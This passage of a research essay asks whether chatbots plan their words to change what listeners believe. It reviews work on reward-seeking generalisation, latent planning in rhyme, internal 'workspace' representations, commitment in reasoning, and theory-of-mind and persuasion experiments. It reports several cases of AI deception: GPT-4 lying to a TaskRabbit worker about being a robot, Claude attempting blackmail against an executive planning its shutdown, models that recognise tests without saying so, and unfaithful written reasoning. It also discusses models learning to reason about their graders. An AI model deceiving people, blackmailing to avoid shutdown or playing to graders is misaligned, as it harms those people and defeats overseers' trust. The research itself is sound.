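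In the post's simulations, which use more realistic, partial transfer between environments, reward-seeking also takes over once training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and plotting the two quantities on logarithmic scales gives a boundary close to a straight line. The result depends on two assumptions, that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help when the model reasons about the grader, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

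One reader objected that a strategy can generalise widely without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. Taking account of the listener might be another such strategy, since it would help with essay feedback, condolences, customer complaints and explanations of tax law. By the logic of the toy model, preference training on a wide range of conversations should favour it over learning a separate style for each kind. But only some training tasks have a listener, while all of them have a grader, so the advantage should shift from modelling listeners to modelling graders as developers add mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks.

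Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such arguments measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the change in a trait's frequency by the training pressures behind it. The paper likewise predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Researchers could use the same method to study listener-directed reasoning by measuring how often a model reasons about the listener's response in each environment, how much better its answers score when it does, and how far the reasoning spreads.

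### The same experiment with a listener

Højmark and colleagues point out that their method could measure other dispositions, but no published study appears to have used it on beliefs about how listeners respond. The essay example suggests how such a study might work. The chatbot has two words for an essay, "stunning" and "promising". Documents teach one copy that writers take "stunning" as sincere praise and "promising" as a polite rejection, while graders reward "promising". The other copy learns the reverse on both points. Then

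listener gap = rate of "stunning" (writers are convinced by "stunning") − rate of "stunning" (writers are convinced by "promising").

The grader wants the opposite word each time, so a model can't follow both. The experimenters would also need both strong and weak essays, because a candid chatbot and a flatterer would say the same thing about a good one.

| What guides the chatbot | Gap on weak essays | Gap on strong essays |
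|---|---|---|
| A habit of saying "stunning" | Zero | Zero |
| What the grader rewards | Negative | Negative |
| Giving the writer an accurate belief | Negative | Positive |
| Giving the writer a favourable belief | Positive | Positive |

The last two rows would both support the weak claim, since a candid speaker aims at the listener's belief as much as a flatterer does. A sceptic could still say that the copies had only learned new definitions, in which "promising" means "excellent". A second pair of copies would help answer this objection. Their documents would give the words the same meanings but differ on whether feedback ever changes writers' opinions of their own work. A chatbot that praises in order to be believed has less reason to praise writers whose opinions won't change, while one that praises because writers enjoy it has as much reason as before.

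The method performed worst in validation on the model trained to please users, so a gap near zero would be hard to interpret. The most informative version of the test would follow one model from its base stage through preference training, as the researchers did with o3. A gap already present at the base stage would mean that the chatbot had learned from human writing to take account of listeners, while a gap that appeared only later would support the effect hypothesis.

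## Do models plan what to say before they say it?

A chatbot that chooses its words to convince a user has to represent something about where its answer is going as it chooses them. Stone and Stojnić doubted that chatbots commit themselves to outcomes, and a state that settled an answer's direction in advance would partly answer that doubt. Researchers have looked for such states mostly in rhyming couplets and in the choice between "a" and "an".

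### Reading ahead is not enough

A probe can often identify a word that a model hasn't written yet, but the model may not have planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time.

Hanna and Ameisen rechecked an earlier claim of planning to see whether models use what a probe finds. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to add a sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced the model's entire internal state at that point with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other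 animal, and most kept the original one. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" fit many other animals.

They therefore count something as latent planning only if the model has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write a particular word or concept later on, beyond the very next word.
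2. **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write words that prepare the way for that word or concept.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because any model would write "is" there even without representing the city that comes next.

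### The rabbit and the habit

The best-known evidence that a model meets both conditions comes from 2025 experiments by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's the plan?* Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit".

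The researchers could also insert a word that didn't fit the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line on the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

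### The accountant

Lindsey's team studied a few examples from one commercial model. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". A model that hasn't yet determined the noun will tend to write "a", which is more common.

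All five models were good at writing "a" where it was right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got it right more than 80% of the time. To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into features that each tend to respond to one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the accountant features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely.

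The accountant features' effect on "an" must normally pass through an intermediate step. When the researchers froze the rest of the network, so that these features could act on the output only directly, most of the effect disappeared. This counts against the possibility that "accountant" and "an" are just stored close together, so that activating one automatically favours the other.

Another task shows that a model can have the necessary knowledge and still not plan with it. If there were five dogs and four went away, the text should continue "Now there is 1". Smaller models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, since they got the number right whichever verb the researchers supplied, but they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

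Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seems to have worked out the rhyme mostly at a late stage. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so these models planned forward but showed little backward planning.

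Some short phrases were exceptions. A feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the", and one for "dream" could lead it to write "had a recurring". But when the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, even the largest model wrote a coherent sentence adapted to the word only about 10% of the time.

### Where a plan is kept

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of both kinds of planning in all of them, though the signs were weaker in small models. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average difference between a model's internal states on lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in the other, then added it to the model's internal state at the end of a new first line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above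 where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers tested whether the middle of the line led up to its final word. They deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in that word again. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to someone who hasn't seen the first line. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict.

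However, the intervention that worked in every model changed the state at the last word of the first line, which may be much like changing the word itself. If that word is "wing", a model could find a rhyme by attending back to it while writing the second line, without having chosen the rhyme in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by swapping internal states between runs. The first line ended in "doom" in one run and "dread" in the other. They copied the state from the "dread" run into the "doom" run, either at the rhyme word or at the line break after it, and checked which word the next line rhymed with. A successful swap at the rhyme word produced "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

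In 13 of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, swapping at the line break had almost no effect, although a probe could read the coming rhyme there in the largest models. These models kept relying on the rhyme word. Only in Gemma-3-27B did the swap at the line break work, producing the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. About halfway through that network, the choice of rhyme stopped depending on the rhyme word and started depending on the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The 63% is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. But Maar and colleagues had also found that intervening at the line break worked well only in this model and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

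| Models and task | Does the later word change? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Usually | Yes, in the published examples |
| Qwen-3 14B, "an accountant" | Often | Yes, one word ahead |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B, couplets | About 40% of the time | Hardly |
| Maar and colleagues' 23 models, couplets | Yes, less in the weakest rhymers | Yes, more in larger models |
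| Gemma-3-27B, swap at the line break | Up to 63% of the time | Not measured |
| Ma and Rui's other 13 models, swap at the line break | Hardly | Not measured |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Many models use the required rhyme to guide a line, larger ones do so more effectively, and only a few store it in a separate place before the line begins. For a functional intention, it may not matter much where the target is stored, since a model that retrieves the rhyme again at each word could still be writing toward it. It matters more whether the words in between are suited to reaching the target, and the evidence on this from open models is mixed.

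Hanna and Ameisen also found that models used different planning mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and that a model could plan in one task but not in another. Evidence that a model plans its rhymes is therefore only modest evidence that it plans its compliments.

### Thoughts without words

In a couplet, only a few words separate the plan from its result. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examines content that a model may hold for longer or never express. The researchers built a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the tool estimates how much an internal state would raise the chance of the model writing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts.

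Using the tool, the researchers found a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was active at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The adjective before the rhyme changed too, from "coming" to "morning", as it should if the model chooses earlier words to fit a rhyme it has already planned.

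They also asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" was the most prominent word inside the model for much of its processing. In another test, they told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and inserted "lightning" while it read this. Claude named lightning only when its answer reached the point of saying what the thought was. So it could hold on to a concept until it had occasion to use it, as a speaker with an unspoken aim would need to do.

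The researchers call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information. Many tasks bypass it. For example, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

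This suggests a way to tell habitual flattery from planned flattery. If a chatbot praises a weak essay as automatically as it continues a Spanish paragraph, changing the workspace's contents should not affect the praise. If the praise depends on a concept in the workspace, such as "reassure", replacing that concept should change the praise. The paper doesn't report this experiment, and the result would not be conclusive, because a well-practised aim might also bypass the workspace.

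### Changing its mind

A plan can guide a few words without being the kind of commitment that Bratman thought intentions involve. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how firmly an open model, gpt-oss-20b, holds to a decision. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it reasoned in writing before choosing each move.

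The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes again. Every finished decision has such a point, so only its position is informative. The median commitment point was about halfway through the reasoning. Early on, the preferred move changed between consecutive checks about 13% of the time. If it had kept changing at that rate, the final stable stretch would typically have covered no more than a tenth of the reasoning.

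The researchers then tried to change the model's preference by adding a sentence to its reasoning that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and asserted that its second choice was the correct move. When the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the second choice. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

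This looks like weak commitment, since the added sentence gave no reason to switch. But the sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, as if the model had just reached that conclusion from looking at the grid, and people also find it hard to disregard a conclusion they think they have just reached. Presenting the same claim as coming from a user, or with reasons of varying quality, would make it easier to tell stubbornness from good sense. The model did become harder to sway as it grew more confident, so it has something like degrees of commitment, at least when choosing moves on a grid.

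### Plans in writing

The most famous written plan of this kind comes from a test OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. An early version of the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he helped.

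If we take the plan at face value, the model aimed to affect what its listener believed, and the weak claim is true of that conversation. But both the plan and the lie could have come from a familiar script, since fiction is full of characters who use an excuse to hide who they are. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose starting from the assumption that a language model only retrieves stored replies, like a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, and then asking what evidence refutes it. They think that models do more than retrieve, since models can blend patterns from their training into something new. Even so, a new lie could follow a new plan without the plan having caused it.

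We have good reason to distrust models' written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. When Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two.

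In the grid experiments, written reasoning was a poor guide to when the model decided. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions where the text settled on a move, and in all but a handful, the model's preference had stabilised earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. The reasoning still influenced the decision. When the researchers gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in response to the prompt. Editing the model's internal states during the last few words of reasoning had much less effect.

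*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case in which a model reported in its written reasoning something that did affect its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant who learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 71% of runs, Claude wrote that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed its internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

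Claude did not always mention such recognition in its replies. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, "fake" and "injection" were prominent in its workspace, but its reply didn't mention the results. If a chatbot writes "I should reassure her", we have some evidence of an aim, which we can check by editing the sentence and seeing whether the praise changes. We therefore learn much less when a chatbot writes no such sentence, since it may have an aim that it doesn't state.

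### From a word to a listener

When a model plans to end a line on "light", the planned outcome is part of the text, whereas an effect on a listener is outside it. A chatbot might meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by planning to end its comment on the weak essay with "stunning" and choosing the earlier words to build up to it, yet have only an elaborate habit of wording.

To support the weak claim, the model would have to represent the writer's reaction, such as her feeling reassured (the first condition), and find different words when the usual ones wouldn't produce that reaction (the second). None of the rhyming experiments involved a listener whose reactions could vary. They do show that a network trained on text can represent an outcome in advance and arrange its words to reach it, which removes one general reason for thinking a chatbot couldn't have an intention towards a listener.

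These studies reveal little about whether preference training contributes to planning. In Maar and colleagues' tests, planning was generally stronger in instruction-tuned models than in the base models they came from. Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent difference between base and instruction-tuned models in task performance. Base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an" for "accountant", while instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" in "there is 1 dog", perhaps because their later training included a lot of mathematics. In both studies, the base models could already do at least some of what planning requires.

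The workspace study also compared Claude with its base model on conversational prompts. In one, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. At that point, "unsafe" and "dangerous" were prominent in the finished Claude, while the base model had only words like "pain" and "feels". In nine other prompts, users mentioned a death in passing while asking about something practical. Both models replied with sympathy, but the finished Claude tended to represent words like "sorry" and "loss" while it was still reading. Later training apparently taught it to start preparing its response to a person sooner. But the researchers read these states without changing them, and the later training combined several methods, so the effect can't be attributed to preference training.

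Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why some of those methods might encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the text and continues from that. In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake, so planning ahead is more useful. This would apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback and equally to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where there is no reader, but not to direct preference optimisation on answers that other models wrote. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same raters' preferences using each method, and another copy by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If only the copies trained by reinforcement learning planned further ahead, the cause would be practice at continuing their own text rather than anything the raters preferred.

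## Do models represent the listener's beliefs and use them?

To convince the writer that her essay is strong, a chatbot needs more than a plan for its words. It also needs some estimate of what she already thinks and of what an answer would do to her opinion. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind". When researchers look for it in chatbots, the term can cover several things a chatbot might do:

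1. predict what a character in a story believes;
2. represent what the person it is talking to believes;
3. let that representation affect its answer;
4. choose its answer in order to change what that person believes.

Only the last of these is the weak claim. A chatbot might register that the writer thinks her essay is hopeless and reply more gently for that reason, without trying to change her mind.

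### Characters in stories

In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and someone moves it to a box. Anyone who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket will expect her to look there. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that large language models could pass tests like this, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the best models now match people on many of these tests, but small changes in format can still make them fail. Smaller models do worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found that what a character knew affected the models' predictions, but less than it affects people's.

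Passing the test doesn't show how a model does it, so researchers have examined models' internal activations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the open model Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story was followed by a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. Probes on many of the model's attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether the main character believed it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle of the network did so with more than 80% accuracy.

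The researchers then pushed the most informative heads towards their state when a character believes something false. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes left it at 33%. Its accuracy when the character's belief was true fell from 95% to 85%. It got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%, so the push didn't just make it give the false-belief answer every time. Pushing only on the character's belief did almost nothing, perhaps because the model's own representation of the facts was too strong. The effective push strengthened the representation of the character's belief and weakened the model's own representation of the facts.

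In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure Llama-3-70B follows to track characters' beliefs. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model tags each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses the tags for Carla and the cup to find the tag for the drink, then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

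The best evidence for this is a mistake that the researchers predicted and then produced. They took internal states from the model's run on another story, where the first drink was tea and the right answer was "tea", and copied them into its run on Bob and Carla's story, where the first drink was beer. A state from late in the network made the model answer "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by that point. A state from somewhat earlier made it answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The earlier state carried only the tag for the first drink, so the model retrieved the first drink in Bob and Carla's story.

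If the story says that one character can watch the other, the model uses a similar lookup to give the observer the other's knowledge. So the model systematically tracks two characters' beliefs separately, at least in short stories with a fixed form. But Bob and Carla don't read the model's answer, and these experiments don't show that the model also tracks the beliefs of the person who typed the question.

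### What a chatbot represents about its user

Models represent some things about the listener. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and others read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social status from the internal states of an open chatbot. Their dashboard displayed these estimates beside the conversation, and changing an estimate changed the chatbot's answers.

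*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) extended this to 13 traits and three newer open models. Facts about a user can't show what a model takes the user to be like, so the researchers gave each model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then compressed the model's internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and wrote these into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers about the user as the first.

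Editing those numbers changes the model's picture of the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at one trait switched the model's answer about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an equally large edit to the uncompressed state and 13% for a random edit. The edits also affected behaviour. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of the same requests after the researchers edited its picture of the user's intentions from hostile to harmless. Editing its picture of the user's gender changed the refusal rate no more than a random edit did.

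This is good evidence that a representation of the user can shape an answer, but none of the 13 traits is an opinion about the subject of the conversation. The closest are whether the user trusts AI and whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or persuasion. A model could represent the writer as a trusting person who wants confirmation without estimating how good she thinks her essay is.

Two problems would complicate the search for such an estimate. First, editing one trait also changed about 37% of the answers about other traits. Scepticism and hostility lie in almost the same direction in these models, so an edit meant to portray the writer as sceptical may also portray her as hostile. Second, models represent a trait differently when users announce it than when they merely show it. Probes trained on announcements such as "I'm a student" scored about 0.99 out of 1 on similar announcements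 but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations.

### Knowing what someone wants and ignoring it

People who share their work sometimes want criticism and sometimes just want someone to be pleased for them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models can tell which one a person wants and whether they act on it. Kwon calls the second wish "recognition", but "acknowledgement" avoids confusion with Grice's unrelated recognition condition.

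Each message ended by presenting one of 60 objects, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the words before this differed. In one version, the sender was proud and didn't usually share things; in the other, the sender asked for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe to tell the two versions apart from the model's internal state just before it began to reply. To make sure the probe wasn't just picking up certain words, Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each version, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right, about the same as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe got 74% right early in the network and 100% further in.

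The probe also reached 100% accuracy at its best point in five other open models, from four families in all. Its accuracy was 87% to 95% when the sender never stated the wish and the model had to infer it from a detail such as the object being a birthday present for the sender's mother or a portfolio piece. Some of that accuracy could come from the words themselves, since a method that only counted words got 65% right on these messages.

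The replies were another matter. The table shows how often each model simply acknowledged the work, without offering feedback, when that was what the sender wanted:

| Model | Normally | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three often offered feedback that nobody had asked for. "Steering" means pushing the model's internal state in the direction that separates the two wishes, at whichever point in the network this worked best. On the two models where Kwon ran the comparison, none of 48 random pushes of the same size had as much effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe could read the wish perfectly several layers (stages of processing) before steering worked, so the information seems to be present before it can influence the reply.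 Telling the model what the sender wanted worked almost as well as steering, but a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced acknowledgement from 65% to 45%.

As a side effect, steering reduced how often senders who had asked for blunt criticism got it, from 77% and 80% of replies to 7% and 12% in the two smaller Qwen models. Kwon takes this to mean that the represented wish overrode the written request, and points out that the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to one that tracks feedback itself. This is reasonable, but suppressing criticism in general would have had the same side effect. When Kwon tried a different pair of wishes, for sympathy or for solutions, probes could still detect the wish (71% to 86%), but steering did no better than steering in random directions.

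Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain that philosophers count an internal state as a representation only if its function is to carry information and, by doing so, drive behaviour. By that standard, a successful probe is not enough, because it doesn't show that the state drives behaviour. In the three models that often ignored the wish, the steering results provide some of the missing evidence, but they show what the state can do when someone amplifies it, which may be more than it normally does.

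Kwon's most useful result on preference training is that probes recovered the same information from the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with 99% accuracy. So the models learned to tell what a sender wants by predicting human writing, before anyone rated their answers. Later training didn't ensure that they used this information, since the finished versions of both are among the three models that often failed to act on it. That training may even have taught them to offer feedback whatever the sender wanted. Kwon didn't measure how the base models reply, so we can't tell whether later training strengthened or weakened the link between the sender's wish and the answer.

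All this puts the model in the role of Grice's hearer, who works out what a speaker is trying to do, whereas the weak claim is about the model as speaker. A model may also represent that the writer wants praise without representing whether she would believe it, so evidence that it represents her wishes doesn't show that it represents her beliefs.

### Using beliefs and changing them

Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is saying correctly what someone knows, from functional theory of mind, which is acting on it. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested both in a simulated house where several agents have different information and can exchange only a few messages. On the harder tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, though they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. But the researchers had generated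 those tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro succeeded 39% of the time but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so acting on what others know isn't always harder than stating it.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler game. Two copies of a model each received a profession and the same four words, and had to pick the same word without communicating. If only one player knew the other's profession, that player should choose the word that suited it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time. Most of the other models did so in 20% to 30% of games, often because they treated their own knowledge as shared. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini did poorly unless prompted to consider its partner's knowledge.

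These games reward taking account of a partner's beliefs. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could change a partner's beliefs. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policies, and knew nine facts about the policies, four of which the target didn't know. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would push the target towards a different policy. The target was a program that responded only to facts and answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing.

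| | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Could see what the target knew and valued | 65% | 22% |
| Had to find out by asking | 6% | 29% |

When o3 had to ask what the target knew, it did no better than chance, which the researchers put at 10%. It revealed more than five facts per game, while human persuaders asked more questions and revealed about half as many facts. Yet when people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51% of games without seeing what they knew, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Each group played fewer than 50 games, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their beliefs, for example through rhetoric.

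Still, the 65% shows o3 choosing words for their effect on a belief. To win those games, it had to pick out facts that would move this target and hold back facts that would move it the wrong way, although it was following instructions and had been given the target's state of mind. The 6% is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues grant that it could reflect poor planning over several steps, or trouble with an unhelpful partner. o3 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

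*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters true or false beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms to control what they saw. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Models and people both did better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

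Some tasks required making one character believe something about what another believed, and the newer models did no worse on these than on the simpler ones. This is slightly relevant to the strong claim, which requires a speaker to deal with beliefs about other minds. But no character had to form a belief about what the model itself was trying to do. The goals also came from the instructions, as in the "banana" test on GPT-4, so the results don't show whether preference training gives a chatbot such a goal of its own.

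### An experiment on the listener's beliefs

Nobody seems to have changed only a model's representation of what its listener believes, then checked whether the model changes its words to bring the listener to the same final belief. Researchers could test this with an essay of average quality and a message from its writer that doesn't reveal her opinion of it. They would first look for the internal state that tracks a writer's opinion, using ordinary conversations in which confidence or discouragement shows. They would then alter that state while the model reads the same message and essay, so that it represents her as confident in one run and discouraged in another.

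Readers with no prior opinion would judge the strength of each answer, meaning the factor by which it multiplies their odds that the essay is good enough to send. If the writer responds to the answer as they do, then

her final odds = her initial odds × the strength of the answer.

Suppose the chatbot aims to leave her thinking there is a 50% chance, which is odds of 1 to 1. The answers should then look like this:

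| The model represents her as giving the essay | Aim at a 50% belief | Fixed style | Habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance (odds of 4) | Strength ¼: dwell on the faults | Same answer | Praise |
| A 50% chance (odds of 1) | Strength 1: balanced | Same answer | Balanced |
| A 20% chance (odds of ¼) | Strength 4: dwell on the merits | Same answer | Criticism |

If we plot log strength against log represented odds, an aim at a fixed belief gives a slope of −1, a fixed style gives 0, and a habit of agreeing gives a positive slope. A real model's slope might well fall between these values. A flatterer trying to raise the listener's opinion as high as possible would praise the essay in every row, as would a model with a habit of praising. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to alter a different state, the model's estimate of whether the listener believes compliments.

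The experiment would need to check that the edit changes the model's answer about what the writer thinks of her essay, but not its answer about how good the essay is. Changing only the first answer could be difficult, because the push that worked for Zhu and colleagues also changed the model's own view. The experiment would also need to check that random pushes of the same size have little effect, and that the same is true of editing the opinion of someone else in the conversation, such as the writer's sister.

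A slope near −1 could still come from a learned rule to encourage timid writers and criticize confident ones. A second turn would help to rule this out. Suppose the writer replies only "Thanks", and the researchers edit the model's state so that it represents her as either persuaded or unmoved. A model that aims to influence what she believes should drop the matter if it represents her as persuaded and try another argument if it represents her as unmoved. This would also be a cleaner version of Ward and colleagues' test on GPT-4, where the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to set.

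To find out what preference training contributes, researchers would repeat these tests on a base model continuing a written dialogue, and on the same model just before and just after preference training. A copy trained only on checkable problems would again serve as a control. Kwon's results suggest that the base model may well represent the writer's opinion already but make little use of it. If so, and the slope fell towards −1 during preference training, the training would have connected existing knowledge of listeners to an aim. The slope could instead turn positive, since raters tend to like answers that agree with the user. Preference training would then have taught the model to use its knowledge of the writer's opinion mainly to echo it.

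Testing the strong claim would also require editing the model's estimate of whether the writer can see what the model is trying to get her to believe. A speaker who meets Grice's recognition condition relies on her seeing this and should make the point more plainly if she seems to have missed it, whereas someone like the man with the handkerchief would be glad she had missed it.
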